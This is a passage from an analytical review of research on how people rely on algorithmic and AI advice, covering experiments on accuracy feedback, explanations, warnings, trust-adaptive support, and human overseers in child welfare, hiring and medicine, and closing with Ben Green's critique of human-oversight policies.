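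Yin and colleagues also compared how often each person followed the model before and after the feedback. In their first experiment, agreement with the model rose in every group, even among people who had read that it was right 95% of the time and then learned that it had been right only 80%. The results fit the idea that people compared the model's performance with their own, since only 68 of the 1,994 participants had been at least as accurate as the model. If people in the 95% group had instead compared its performance with its stated accuracy, they should have followed it less.

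The second experiment found an exception. People who had read that the model was right 90% of the time, and then learned that it had been right 55% of the time, did not significantly increase their use of it, even if they had done worse than the model themselves. They may have stopped trusting it because it fell so far short of its stated accuracy.

Feedback raised reliance among the American participants but lowered it among the Japanese students in Osaka, possibly because the Americans had overrated themselves beforehand and the students had underrated themselves. People who learn their own accuracy can judge better whether an algorithm would help them. Yin and colleagues recommend that people make their own predictions before using a model, so that they find out how good they are. Tse and colleagues' results support this advice for poor algorithms as well as good ones.

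### An aid that was right 60%, 75% or 90% of the time

People may be better at deciding how often to use an algorithm than at resisting its mistakes once they have seen its advice. In the camouflaged-soldier experiment where the aid gave its verdict first, Dzindolet and colleagues randomly assigned participants to an aid with one of three levels of accuracy and told them how accurate it was. Regardless of the aid's accuracy, participants made more errors on slides it got wrong (27%) than on slides it got right (13%), which the researchers interpreted as misuse.

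The gap between 27% and 13% alone does not prove misuse. The aid scanned the photograph for contrasts, so it might have failed on the slides where the soldier blended in best. In that case, people would have missed many of those soldiers even without the aid. To rule this out, researchers would need to know how often people err on the same slides without advice.

Even if the aid's errors fell on slides at random, a sensible user would err more often when the aid was wrong. Suppose a person is right 80% of the time, has an aid that is right 90% of the time, and can't tell when either is mistaken. She should always follow the aid, so she will err on every slide it gets wrong and none it gets right, the largest possible gap between the two error rates.

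Total errors are a better guide. If participants' two error rates had been the same with all three aids, their total errors would have been as follows.

| Aid's accuracy | Participants' overall error | Error from always following the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 18.6% | 40% |
| 75% | 16.5% | 25% |
| 90% | 14.4% | 10% |

Dzindolet and colleagues define misuse as relying on an aid when ignoring it would give better results. By that definition, participants with the most accurate aid (90%) were underusing it, even though they erred twice as often on the slides it got wrong, because they would have made fewer errors by following it every time. To tell whether participants misused the 60% aid, we would need to know how often people err without it. If they err on more than 18.6% of slides unaided, even this aid helped them.

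The stronger evidence of a problem is that the aid's accuracy seemed to make no difference. A person who is right 80% of the time should give little or no weight to an aid that is right 60% of the time, so the gap ought to be small with the worst aid and large with the best. Dzindolet and colleagues suggest that accuracy may have had no effect because participants learned about it only early in the task, and that continual feedback might have changed this. Another possible explanation, based on the results from Osaka, is that people knew how accurate the aid was but not how accurate they were themselves.

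### Relying on an algorithm only for hard cases

People can also use knowledge of their own ability within a task. Researchers at the University of New South Wales showed students moving dots and asked whether some of them were drifting left or right. Most students were right about 95% of the time on easy displays but did little better than chance on hard ones. They could press a key to get a recommendation from an algorithm that they knew was right 70% of the time on both kinds. The best strategy was therefore to use it only on the hard displays.

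In an experiment with 162 students, most had learned to do roughly this. They requested the algorithm on only 8% of easy displays. Students who had practised only on easy displays requested it on 30% of hard ones, compared with 40% for those who had also practised on hard ones. The extra practice therefore increased reliance on hard displays, where the algorithm was better than the students, but not on easy ones, where it was worse.

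In a further experiment with 65 students, some were told directly that they would do better by using the algorithm on hard displays. Students given this hint requested the algorithm on 56% of hard displays, compared with 47% for the others, and on 17% of easy displays, compared with 11%. Neither difference was significant, nor was the interaction between the hint and difficulty, but the experiment was too small to show that the hint raised both rates equally. Even with the hint, students got only 65% of the hard displays right, when they could have expected 70% by always using the algorithm.

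When students did request a recommendation, they were better at catching its mistakes if they could do the task themselves. On easy displays, they nearly always agreed with the algorithm when it was right and often overruled it when it was wrong. On hard displays, they agreed with it at least 83% of the time on average, whether it was right or wrong. This was sensible because they couldn't spot its errors and it was more accurate than they were. If the algorithm had been worse than chance on hard displays, agreeing so often would have been a serious mistake, and only feedback or an accurate description of the algorithm could have warned them.

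### When accuracy figures help

Recent work also suggests that people respond to the accuracy of advice more than to its source. Cillo, Sessa and colleagues (2026), in *The role of expectations and explicit accuracy information*, compared advice from algorithms, human experts and systems that combine the two. Participants expected the combined systems to be the most accurate but did not follow their advice more. Giving participants explicit accuracy information increased their use of all three sources, and they relied more on the more accurate ones, whatever their type. The increase across all sources would be a drawback if the least accurate source were less accurate than the people using it, so accuracy figures should come with a comparison to users' own performance.

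Seeing two algorithms side by side may help people judge them. Yin and colleagues describe a 2018 experiment in which Kennedy, Waggoner and Ward asked people to choose between pairs of models for predicting whether offenders would commit new crimes. People paid the most attention to the size of the training data set, the source of the algorithm and its stated accuracy. In the product-demand experiments, where people saw only one algorithm, learning the size of its training set barely changed how much weight they gave it. Comparing two models gives people a standard for judging each number, which they lack when they see only one. But a person who chooses the better of two poor models can still be worse off than if they had used neither.

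People might also avoid algorithms for reasons that accuracy figures can't change. *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025) distinguishes doubts about an algorithm's ability from a dislike of using one. In its model, people judge a piece of work by combining the quality they can see with their prior beliefs about whoever produced it. The clearer the evidence of quality, the less those prior beliefs matter. But people accept the work only if its expected quality exceeds a threshold that reflects their likes and dislikes, and better evidence does not lower this threshold.

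In Antoniou's experiment, participants judged answers to five economics questions and showed no systematic preference for answers attributed to human economists over those attributed to AI chatbots. She varied the stated source and how subjective the questions were, but not the algorithm's accuracy, so her results don't show whether people rely less on an inaccurate one. She also cites Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf (2024), who found that information about an algorithm's performance made people more willing to rely on it, but still less than they should. Some of that remaining reluctance could come from a general dislike of algorithms, which makes people avoid accurate and inaccurate ones alike. An intervention that removed this dislike would increase reliance on both, and people would then depend more on accuracy information to avoid the inaccurate ones.

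## Do explanations and warnings help people tell right advice from wrong?

People who have chosen a good algorithm still have to decide whether to follow each piece of its advice. Designers have mostly tried to help by explaining the advice, so that people can judge its reasoning, or by warning that it may be wrong.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) point out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that in many experiments that seemed to show explanations work, the AI alone was more accurate than the people it advised. In one, people recognised fake hotel reviews 51% of the time unaided and 75% of the time with help from an AI that was right 87% of the time. Their accuracy could therefore have risen simply because they followed the AI more.

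### Explanations that make advice more convincing

Bansal and colleagues removed this advantage by choosing questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. It was right on 84% of the 50 beer reviews and 84% of the 50 book reviews that participants classified as positive or negative. It was right on 65% of 20 logic questions from the LSAT, the entrance exam for American law schools. About 100 people took part in each condition of each task. The comparison group saw the AI's answer and how confident it was. Other groups also saw an explanation, which highlighted the most influential words in a review or gave a short written argument for an LSAT answer.

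Bansal and colleagues found that adding explanations to an AI's answer and confidence did not significantly change people's accuracy on any task. For beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time unaided, 89% with the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when the words behind its answer were also highlighted. But on beer reviews and LSAT questions, explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. They conclude that explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was correct.

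The beer reviews are still evidence against a strictly uniform rise in reliance. The AI was right on 42 of the 50 reviews, so following it 5 percentage points more often on every review would have raised accuracy by 3.4 points. The 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy, calculated from the reported averages and spreads, runs from a fall of about 2.5 points to a rise of about half a point. If the explanations raised reliance noticeably, they must have raised it more on the reviews the AI got wrong.

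That doesn't mean people became worse judges. Suppose they follow 95% of right advice and 45% of wrong advice, which makes them accurate 89% of the time. If they become more willing to accept any advice but stay just as sensitive to its quality, they might follow 97% of right advice and 53% of wrong advice. Reliance on right advice was already near its ceiling, so their accuracy stays at 89%.

Explanations may also have added little because the AI's confidence was already a good guide to whether it was right. It made seven of its eight mistakes on the 25 reviews where it was less confident, and one on the other 25. If people followed it on the more confident half and decided the rest alone, with their usual accuracy of 82%, they would be right 89% of the time, the same as the comparison group.

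Bansal and colleagues also tried highlighting the evidence for both answers when the AI was less confident. People then agreed with the AI less often on those reviews, but their accuracy did not improve significantly. The AI was right on 18 of those 25 reviews, so agreeing with it less often, whether it was right or wrong, would spoil more answers than it corrected.

Book reviews were an exception. Explaining the AI's answer raised participants' accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people found it easy to judge the reviews that the AI got wrong, and they learned after each review whether they and the AI had been right. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people who saw the AI make obvious mistakes learned to rely on it less, despite its explanations. In a sample of participants' comments, 30% of those judging book reviews said they had mostly ignored the AI, compared with 11% of those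 answering LSAT questions.

For the LSAT, one of the researchers wrote a supporting argument for every answer, right or wrong, in the same style. Such arguments can make an answer more appealing, but they do little to help people tell whether it is correct.

### Explanations that make checking cheap

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that over-reliance is partly a choice. People can accept an AI's answer with almost no effort, or they can put in the effort to check it or solve the problem themselves. They weigh that effort against what they expect to gain from it. On this account, an explanation reduces over-reliance only if it makes checking easy enough that people who would have accepted the answer now check it.

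In a simple version of this comparison, people check when

chance that the AI is wrong × value of correcting it > effort of checking.

Suppose an AI is wrong one time in five, a right answer earns 50 cents, and anyone who checks the AI's answer will find the right answer. Checking is then worth 10 cents on average. If solving the problem alone takes effort that a person values at 30 cents, she will accept the AI's answer without checking. She will check if an explanation reduces the effort to 5 cents' worth, but not if it reduces it only to 25 cents' worth. If solving the problem alone takes only 4 cents' worth of effort, she will check with or without an explanation.

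Vasconcelos and colleagues tested these predictions in five studies with 731 people, who had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw its path to that exit highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

In the first study, the highlighted path had no detectable effect on over-reliance in small mazes (10 by 10 squares) or medium ones (25 by 25), but in large mazes (50 by 50) it reduced over-reliance and raised accuracy. In the second study, some people read the path as a list of directions, such as "left, up, right", and had to trace it themselves. They followed wrong suggestions more often than people who saw the path highlighted, and about as often as people who received no explanation.

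The third study made the AI's mistakes even more obvious by turning the path blue after it crossed a wall. Nobody in this group followed a wrong suggestion. Vasconcelos and colleagues take this as a sign that people won't follow an AI they know is wrong, but the group had only 15 members, so up to about 18% of people in general could still make the mistake at least once.

In the fourth study, people followed fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned 50 cents than when it earned 1 cent. In the fifth, people chose between solving mazes for 100 credits with only the AI's suggestion and solving them for fewer credits with an explanation. They gave up about 17 more credits for an explanation on medium mazes than on small ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for written directions, so they valued explanations more when these saved more effort.

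The studies measured how often people followed wrong suggestions but did not separately report how often they followed right ones. However, accuracy rose on large mazes. Right suggestions were four times as common as wrong ones, so accuracy would have fallen if people had begun rejecting both equally often. For accuracy to rise, reliance on right suggestions can have dropped by at most a quarter as much as reliance on wrong ones. The highlighted path therefore helped people tell right suggestions from wrong ones on large mazes.

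### Why explanations helped in mazes but not with reviews

Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that explanations did not reduce over-reliance in the earlier experiments because reviews were easy to judge without help and the arguments for LSAT answers were hard to follow. People spent about 17 seconds on each review and about a minute on each LSAT question. Highlighted words also save little work if checking the AI's answer still requires reading the rest of the review.

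The effort of checking explains why explanations might fail to help, but not why they did harm when the AI was wrong, as Bansal and colleagues found. If an explanation does not make checking easier, that effort gives people no reason to follow wrong advice more than before. The maze studies fit this account, since their written directions neither reduced nor increased over-reliance.

A persuasive explanation could increase over-reliance by making the AI seem more accurate. People would then expect to gain less from checking, even if the effort stayed the same. In the formula, if they believe the AI is wrong one time in ten instead of one in five, checking is worth 5 cents instead of 10. The maze studies could not easily detect this, because Vasconcelos and colleagues tried to keep trust from affecting the results. They did not tell participants how accurate the AI was, and gave no feedback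 after the training phase.

The two sets of explanations also differed in how much they revealed. An unbroken path to an exit proves that the exit is correct, and a path through a wall proves that the AI has made a mistake. Highlighted words in a review don't prove whether the AI is right, even if people can read them quickly. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that they designed perfect explanations, which real systems rarely provide. The effort of checking therefore only partly explains why the results differ. An explanation must make the advice easy to check, and it must also look different when the advice is wrong.

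Some real tasks offer this sort of evidence. If a program quotes a contract clause to support its answer, a lawyer can quickly check whether the clause exists and supports the answer, without reading the whole contract. But she may still miss another clause that changes the meaning of the first.

### Warnings that reduce reliance on right advice too

Designers who worry about over-reliance often try to make people more cautious. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested three ways to do this with 400 people who received advice from GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model. Participants answered two LSAT questions and estimated the number of chickpeas in one jar and jelly beans in another. They answered each question on their own, then saw the advice and answered again. The researchers chose the advice so that good and bad advice were about equally common.

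The comparison group saw GPT-4o's answer and its reasoning. A second group also saw a disclaimer telling them to verify the information. For a third group, the researchers highlighted words that the model had generated with less certainty. The fourth group saw only the reasoning and had to work out what answer it implied.

Bo and colleagues report how often people followed right advice and how often they resisted wrong advice. The table converts the second rate into how often people followed wrong advice. The table leaves out cases where people had already given the advised answer or an estimate close to it. For the jars, people followed the advice if they moved their estimate any distance towards it, and advice counts as helpful if following it would have improved the person's estimate.

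| | LSAT: followed right advice | LSAT: followed wrong advice | Difference | Jars: followed helpful advice | Jars: followed unhelpful advice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and reasoning only | 66% | 56% | 10 points | 91% | 85% | 6 points |
| With disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 27 points | 91% | 78% | 13 points |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 14 points | 93% | 77% | 16 points |
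| Reasoning without the answer | 58% | 37% | 21 points | 67% | 57% | 10 points |

Highlighting uncertain words reduced reliance on wrong LSAT advice by 18 percentage points and on right advice by 14. Only the first drop was statistically significant, but the two were similar in size, which suggests that people mostly became more reluctant to follow any advice. A model's uncertain words are not necessarily the ones that make its answer wrong, so the highlighting may not have helped people much in deciding which advice to reject.

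Withholding the answer had a similar effect on the jar estimates. Reliance on helpful advice fell by 24 points and reliance on unhelpful advice by 28, both significant changes. The cost-benefit account predicts a general fall like this, because people now had to do arithmetic to find out what the advice was, and many apparently didn't think it worth the effort. When Bo and colleagues counted people as following advice only if they moved more than half the distance toward it, this group followed helpful and unhelpful advice equally often, 45% of the time.

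On the LSAT questions, people who saw the disclaimer followed more of the right advice and less of the wrong advice, although neither change was significant alone. Bo and colleagues also divide the rate of following right advice by the rate of following wrong advice. The disclaimer raised this ratio significantly, from 1.17 to 1.62 (p = .04). No other intervention raised it significantly, and the disclaimer did not do so for the jars.

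The ratio can rise just because people follow all advice less. If reliance on right and wrong advice fell from 66% and 56% to 46% and 36%, the ratio would rise from 1.18 to 1.28, although the difference would still be 10 points. The disclaimer also increased the difference, so this flaw doesn't explain its success, but chance might. With three interventions and two tasks, at least one of six independent tests would reach the 5% threshold about a quarter of the time even if no intervention worked. There were also only two LSAT questions, and the disclaimer may work better on them than on other questions.

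It is also unclear why a disclaimer would help people tell right advice from wrong, since they saw the same words beside both. The disclaimer may have prompted them to check the reasoning, which would help only those able to judge it. Bo and colleagues expect the effect to weaken if people see the disclaimer many times and learn to ignore it.

None of the interventions significantly changed the accuracy of people's final answers. One reason is that Bo and colleagues counted switching to a wrong LSAT answer as over-reliance even when the person's first answer was also wrong. Only 36% of first answers were right, so preventing these switches often did not improve accuracy. Overall, 46% of final answers were right, but participants could have reached 62% by always choosing correctly between their own answer and the advice.

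People were also poor judges of their own choices. On the LSAT questions, their confidence rose more after they wrongly followed or rejected advice than after they made the right choice. They would be unlikely, then, to notice on their own that a warning had made them reject good advice.

### Support timed to the user's trust

If explanations raise reliance and warnings lower it, a system could give explanations to people who rely on it too little and warnings to people who rely on it too much. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, tested this on people answering science questions and on doctors diagnosing fictitious patients. For each of 30 problems, participants gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and answered again. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

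These ratings predicted mistakes on the next problem. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise.

Srinivasan and Thomason therefore had the AI explain why its answer might be right when trust was 4 or lower, and why it might be wrong when trust was above 8. They measured "total inappropriate reliance", the share of right advice people rejected plus the share of wrong advice they followed. This equals 100% minus discrimination, so it does not improve if people merely become more or less willing to follow advice.

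When trust was low, supporting explanations reduced total inappropriate reliance by 9% to 38%, depending on the task and on whether the AI was overconfident, and raised accuracy by 10% to 19%. When trust was high, reasons for doubt reduced total inappropriate reliance by 19% to 36% and raised accuracy by 8% to 20%. In a further test with LLaMA-3.1-8B, a real language model, 30 people received both kinds of support and 30 received neither. When trust was low or high, discrimination was 31.8 points with the support and 16.5 without it, and accuracy was 67.8% with the support and 58.4% without it.

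The AI in the main experiments was about as accurate as the people using it. It was right 71% of the time, or 64% when it was overconfident. Without its help, people answered 67% of the science questions correctly and doctors got 74% of the diagnoses right. Some of the largest gains came with the overconfident AI, so the method seems to help even when the AI is slightly less accurate than its users, though nobody has tested it with one that is much less accurate.

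Always showing supporting explanations did not bring similar gains, and it made doctors less accurate. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people who saw many misleading explanations stopped trusting them. People who distrust the advice might also read an explanation critically, while those who trust it may take the explanation as one more reason to agree. That could be why supporting explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong here, whereas the explanations that Bansal and colleagues gave everyone did not.

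The benefit may come partly from slowing people down. Participants who saw a supporting explanation had to wait 15 seconds before giving their final answer. In another experiment, a 10-second pause with no explanation improved decisions when trust was high. Telling distrustful people that the AI was "thinking" for 10 seconds before it answered did not help. That message was untrue, since the AI was doing no extra reasoning.

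The largest effects come from moments when people reported low or high trust. These effects are hard to interpret because people's trust halfway through the experiment depends partly on the explanations they have already seen. If supporting explanations restore trust among the people who are easiest to persuade, those who still report low trust will differ from the distrustful people in the comparison group. Random assignment makes the groups comparable only when all the problems are included, and the gains across all the problems were smaller. Srinivasan and Thomason did not test those overall gains for significance, and each group had only 20 or 30 members.

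A system would also have to measure how much its users trust it. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from how well the AI and the user had done so far, but their methods did poorly at identifying moments of low or high trust. For now, a system would have to ask users repeatedly. It would also have to determine whether their distrust was mistaken.

### Showing people how well they do the task

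People may also misjudge advice because they misjudge their own ability. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) tested a tutorial meant to correct people's view of their ability. The 249 participants answered two sets of six logic questions, with advice from an AI that was right on four questions in each set. After each set, they estimated how many questions they had answered correctly.

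Between the two sets, some participants took a four-question tutorial and then saw the correct answers. Those who had answered wrongly also read why their answer was wrong and the correct one was right. The AI's advice was wrong on two of the four questions, so the tutorial showed participants the AI's mistakes as well as their own. Other participants answered the same questions without feedback. Some people in each group also saw highlighted phrases that had influenced the AI's advice, but the highlighting did not help them rely on the AI more appropriately.

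People who overestimated their own performance relied on the AI too little. After the tutorial, they judged their performance more accurately and relied on the AI more appropriately. But people who had underestimated themselves then relied on it less appropriately, and their answers became less accurate. Across all participants, the improvements in appropriate reliance and accuracy were small and not statistically significant. He et al. suggest that learning how well they had done led some people to believe wrongly that they were better than the AI.

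Learning about their own errors also made the Japanese students who forecast share prices use a good algorithm less, but it reduced their use of a poor one much more. The logic questions came with advice from only one AI, so participants could not benefit by relying less on a poor adviser than on a good one. To use what they had learned about themselves, they had to recognise which questions they were likely to get wrong, which a score for a whole set of questions doesn't show.

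Chance may also have produced part of the contrast between people who overestimated and underestimated themselves. Someone with an even chance of answering each question correctly will get at least five out of six right about 11% of the time. If she expected to get three right, she will seem to have underestimated herself, and she will probably do worse on the next set even if the tutorial has no effect. Someone who had bad luck on the first set will seem to have overestimated herself and will probably improve. Comparing each group before and after the tutorial therefore exaggerates both the harm and the benefit. To measure the tutorial's effect, researchers have to compare these people with others who misjudged themselves in the same way but received no feedback.

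## What a uniform rise in trust does to human oversight

Organisations often have someone review an AI system's outputs before they take effect. This reviewer adds value by overriding wrong outputs and leaving correct ones alone. If she comes to trust the system more but gets no better at recognising its errors, she will override fewer correct outputs, but also fewer wrong ones.

Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are wrong. An overseer starts out sceptical and overrides 60% of the wrong outputs and 20% of the right ones. After her employer does something to build her trust, she overrides 30% of the wrong outputs and 5% of the right ones.

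| | No overseer | Sceptical overseer | Trusting overseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs let through | 50 | 20 | 35 |
| Right outputs overridden | 0 | 190 | about 48 |
| Total mistakes | 50 | 210 | about 83 |
| Sensitivity (d') | – | 1.10 | 1.12 |

She now follows 95% of right outputs instead of 80%, and 70% of wrong ones instead of 40%, so her reliance rises by more percentage points on the wrong outputs, where it does harm. Her sensitivity barely changes, while her criterion falls from −0.29 to −1.08, which means she has become more willing to accept any output.

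If every mistake were equally serious, building the overseer's trust would be a great improvement, but the employer would do better with no overseer, since the system alone makes only 50 mistakes. Having no overseer remains the best choice until a missed error is about 3.2 times as serious as a needless override. Building trust adds 15 missed errors and removes 142.5 needless overrides, so it does harm if a missed error is more than 142.5 ÷ 15 = 9.5 times as serious as a needless override. The trusting overseer is the best choice only between those two figures.

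The value of scepticism therefore depends heavily on what an override involves. A needless override does little harm if it means that a second doctor looks at a scan, so scepticism is worthwhile there, but it does much more harm if it means refusing a loan to someone who would have repaid it.

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies signal detection theory to human oversight. It defines oversight as effective if it reliably reduces the risks of using a system, and examines how features of the task, the system and the person affect sensitivity and the criterion, which it calls response bias. More time for each case might raise an overseer's sensitivity, while praise for the system's record would probably change only the overseer's criterion. The paper also counts unfair outputs among the errors that overseers should detect. These are harder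 to score than inaccurate ones, because somebody first has to choose a standard of fairness.

### Call workers who saw wrong risk scores

In August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania began showing a risk score to the workers who answer its child welfare hotline and decide which calls to investigate. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied what the workers did when a technical fault made some scores wrong. The score ran from 1 to 20 and reflected the risk that a child would be placed outside the home or that someone would call about the child again. If the placement score was 18 or more, the screen said an investigation was "mandatory", and workers needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

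The fault fed wrong values, often zeros, into the calculation, although most scores were still right or nearly right. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores for 11,802 calls and compared them with the scores the workers had seen. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low, but only around 30% of the others. They were less successful at correcting for scores that were too high, and clearly did so only in the highest range. They investigated 66% of all calls marked mandatory, and 57% of those marked mandatory by mistake.

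The recalculated score is only an algorithm's estimate, so agreeing with it doesn't prove that a worker was right. The services provided after the investigations are better evidence. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, social workers later provided services in more than half of the investigated cases whose score had been too low, compared with 15% of the other investigated cases.

The workers could therefore tell some wrong scores from right ones, but this does not show how the tool changed their reliance. Wrongly marked calls involved less risk on average, so workers might have investigated fewer of them even without the tool. If the mark had raised the rate of investigation equally for rightly and wrongly marked calls, any gap between the two would have remained. To measure the change, researchers would need to know how often workers investigated both kinds of call before the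 tool arrived. They could not reconstruct this because they could not tell which earlier scores the fault would have altered.

The county did not test a trust-building measure either. The closest it came was the rule about supervisors, which made following the highest scores the default. Sunstein and Gaffe suggest such defaults as one remedy for algorithm aversion. After the county introduced the tool and the rule together, workers investigated 71% of calls whose recalculated score met the mandatory threshold, up from 58%. Nobody used the tool without the rule, so their effects cannot be separated.

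De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that the workers could still see the county's records, which contained the correct information even when the score was wrong, and that they had learned to make these decisions before the score existed. Workers hired later might therefore not do as well. The tool also gave no explanation of its scores. An explanation could have revealed the fault or persuaded workers that they didn't need to look at the records.

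### Recruiters with a better or a worse AI

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua varied the quality of an AI system and told people how good it was. He hired 181 professional recruiters to decide which of 44 job applicants were good enough at mathematics to interview. The applicants' details came from an international survey of adult skills that had tested their mathematics, so he knew the right answers. Recruiters practised on the first 12 applications, using their assigned AI for eight, and learned after each decision whether they had been right. The table's estimates cover the other 32 applications and exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

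| AI's accuracy | Followed the AI | Right decisions | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 72% | 20 |
| 75% | 53% | 75% | 30 |
| 85% | 74% | 74% | 19 |
| Always right | 85% | 85% | 19 |

Recruiters followed the better AI more often and spent less time on each application, but their decisions were no more accurate (the share of correct decisions differed by one percentage point, p = 0.52). Dell'Acqua concludes that a good AI can lead people to stop paying attention. Recruiters with the 75% AI did better than those with the 85% AI on a score that combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it, a difference of borderline significance (p = 0.05 or 0.06).

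He explains the result with a model like that of Vasconcelos and colleagues, in which people check a recommendation only if the expected gain is worth the effort. If checking is worthwhile only when the AI is wrong more than 20% of the time, a recruiter will check the AI that is 75% accurate but not the one that is 85% accurate. If a message raised her estimate of the weaker AI's accuracy to 85%, she would stop checking that one too.

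The model also implies that algorithm aversion makes decisions more accurate, because people who underrate an AI check its work more. As Dell'Acqua acknowledges, this depends on assuming that people who make the effort always find the right answer. But his recruiters were right only 72% of the time without AI.

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, draws the opposite lesson from the same results. Recruiters with the 85% AI would have been right 85% of the time if they had always followed it, but their overrides reduced this to about 74%. In his view, they were too attentive, and employers should take people out of simple prediction tasks like this one. If all hiring mistakes are equally harmful, he is right about these recruiters, and a measure that made them follow the better AI more often, whether or not it was right, would have improved their decisions.

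The averages also imply that recruiters with the 85% AI followed about 78% of its right recommendations and 48% of its wrong ones, while those with the 75% AI followed 69% of the right ones and only 5% of the wrong ones. The 5% figure is hard to believe, which weakens the apparently strong support for the idea that a less accurate AI keeps people alert. If recruiters had ignored the 75% AI completely, and their errors had been unrelated to its errors, they would still have agreed with it about 61% of the time, which is more than the 53% in the results. Some of the contrast may come from how the experiment recorded whether people followed the AI.

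As Collins points out, the descriptions of the two AIs differed in tone as well as in accuracy. Recruiters read that the better one had performed "very well" and made "a few mistakes", and that the other had performed "well" and made "some mistakes". The first description resembles a trust-building message, but no recruiter read it about the weaker AI. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of better performance from the effect of a more favorable description.

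### Doctors who received wrong advice

Recent trials with doctors have mostly measured how far wrong advice misleads them, without testing a measure meant to build trust. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six fictitious cases to diagnose, with the option of consulting recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers offered half the doctors unaltered recommendations and the other half recommendations with serious errors inserted in three of the six cases. About 70% in each group chose to consult them, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

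Independent reviewers gave the doctors' reasoning an average score of 84.9% when the recommendations were unaltered and 73.3% when some contained errors, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the errors lowered scores only in the three cases that contained them, scores in those cases fell by about 28 points. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Wrong advice still affected them, but the trial had no untrained doctors for comparison, so the training may have reduced the effect.

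The trial also had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether flawed advice is worse than none. A review of medical education, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals that made this comparison. Correct AI support made their decisions much more accurate, and incorrect support made them less accurate than they were unaided.

An experiment by Dratsch and colleagues comes closer to testing the effect of trust. *Augmentation or erosion?*, another review, describes how they asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when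 it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Because every radiologist saw the ten correct suggestions first, the experiment can't show how much those suggestions contributed to the later mistakes.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), by the same team that earlier inserted errors into ChatGPT's recommendations, tested a way to help doctors catch such errors. In the study, 72 doctors diagnosed six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The recommendations for three of the cases contained deliberate errors. Half of the doctors also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark, along with a traffic light and a numerical rating for each recommendation. The ratings came from three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence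 interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The ratings differed from case to case, so they could have helped doctors tell right recommendations from wrong ones. But greater caution about every recommendation could also have raised the average score. Suppose doctors would reach the right diagnosis alone in 70% of cases, and that they start following 20 percentage points fewer recommendations of both kinds. Their accuracy rises by 14 points (70% of 20) in the three cases with wrong recommendations and falls by 6 points (30% of 20) in the other three, for an average gain of 4 points. The ratings may also work less well outside the trial, because other models can probably detect an error a researcher inserted more easily than one they would have made themselves.

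Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, used errors that a model had made on its own. They asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 real cases, either unaided or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood, or step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses most often when they saw the list. They gave its first diagnosis in 63% to 80% of the cases where it was wrong, compared with 25% to 31% for the plain diagnosis and 30% for the step-by-step reasoning.

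Radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were right 7.2 percentage points more often than those who saw a plain diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues infer that the reasoning helps doctors identify errors, but the results for wrong diagnoses offer little support for this, because doctors followed those diagnoses about as often with the reasoning as without it. The gain may have come largely from better advice. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75% when it gave a plain diagnosis, and the reasoning had no significant advantage in cases where GPT-4 was right in both formats or wrong in both.

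### Can oversight make a flawed algorithm look safe?

In the example, the trusting overseer overrides about 63 outputs in every 1,000, down from 220. Her approval is now a less reliable sign that an output is correct, because 3.7% of the outputs she approves are wrong, compared with 2.6% before. A manager who sees only the number of overrides might conclude that the system has improved.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green makes a broader argument of this kind against laws that require people to oversee government algorithms. He writes that most research suggests people cannot provide the protection against errors and biases that these laws depend on. He argues that the laws therefore create a false sense of security and reduce the pressure on vendors and policymakers to answer for harm the algorithms cause. An agency can then adopt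 a flawed algorithm on the grounds that a person has the last word. Green proposes that agencies justify using an algorithm, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and submit both to public review before they adopt it.

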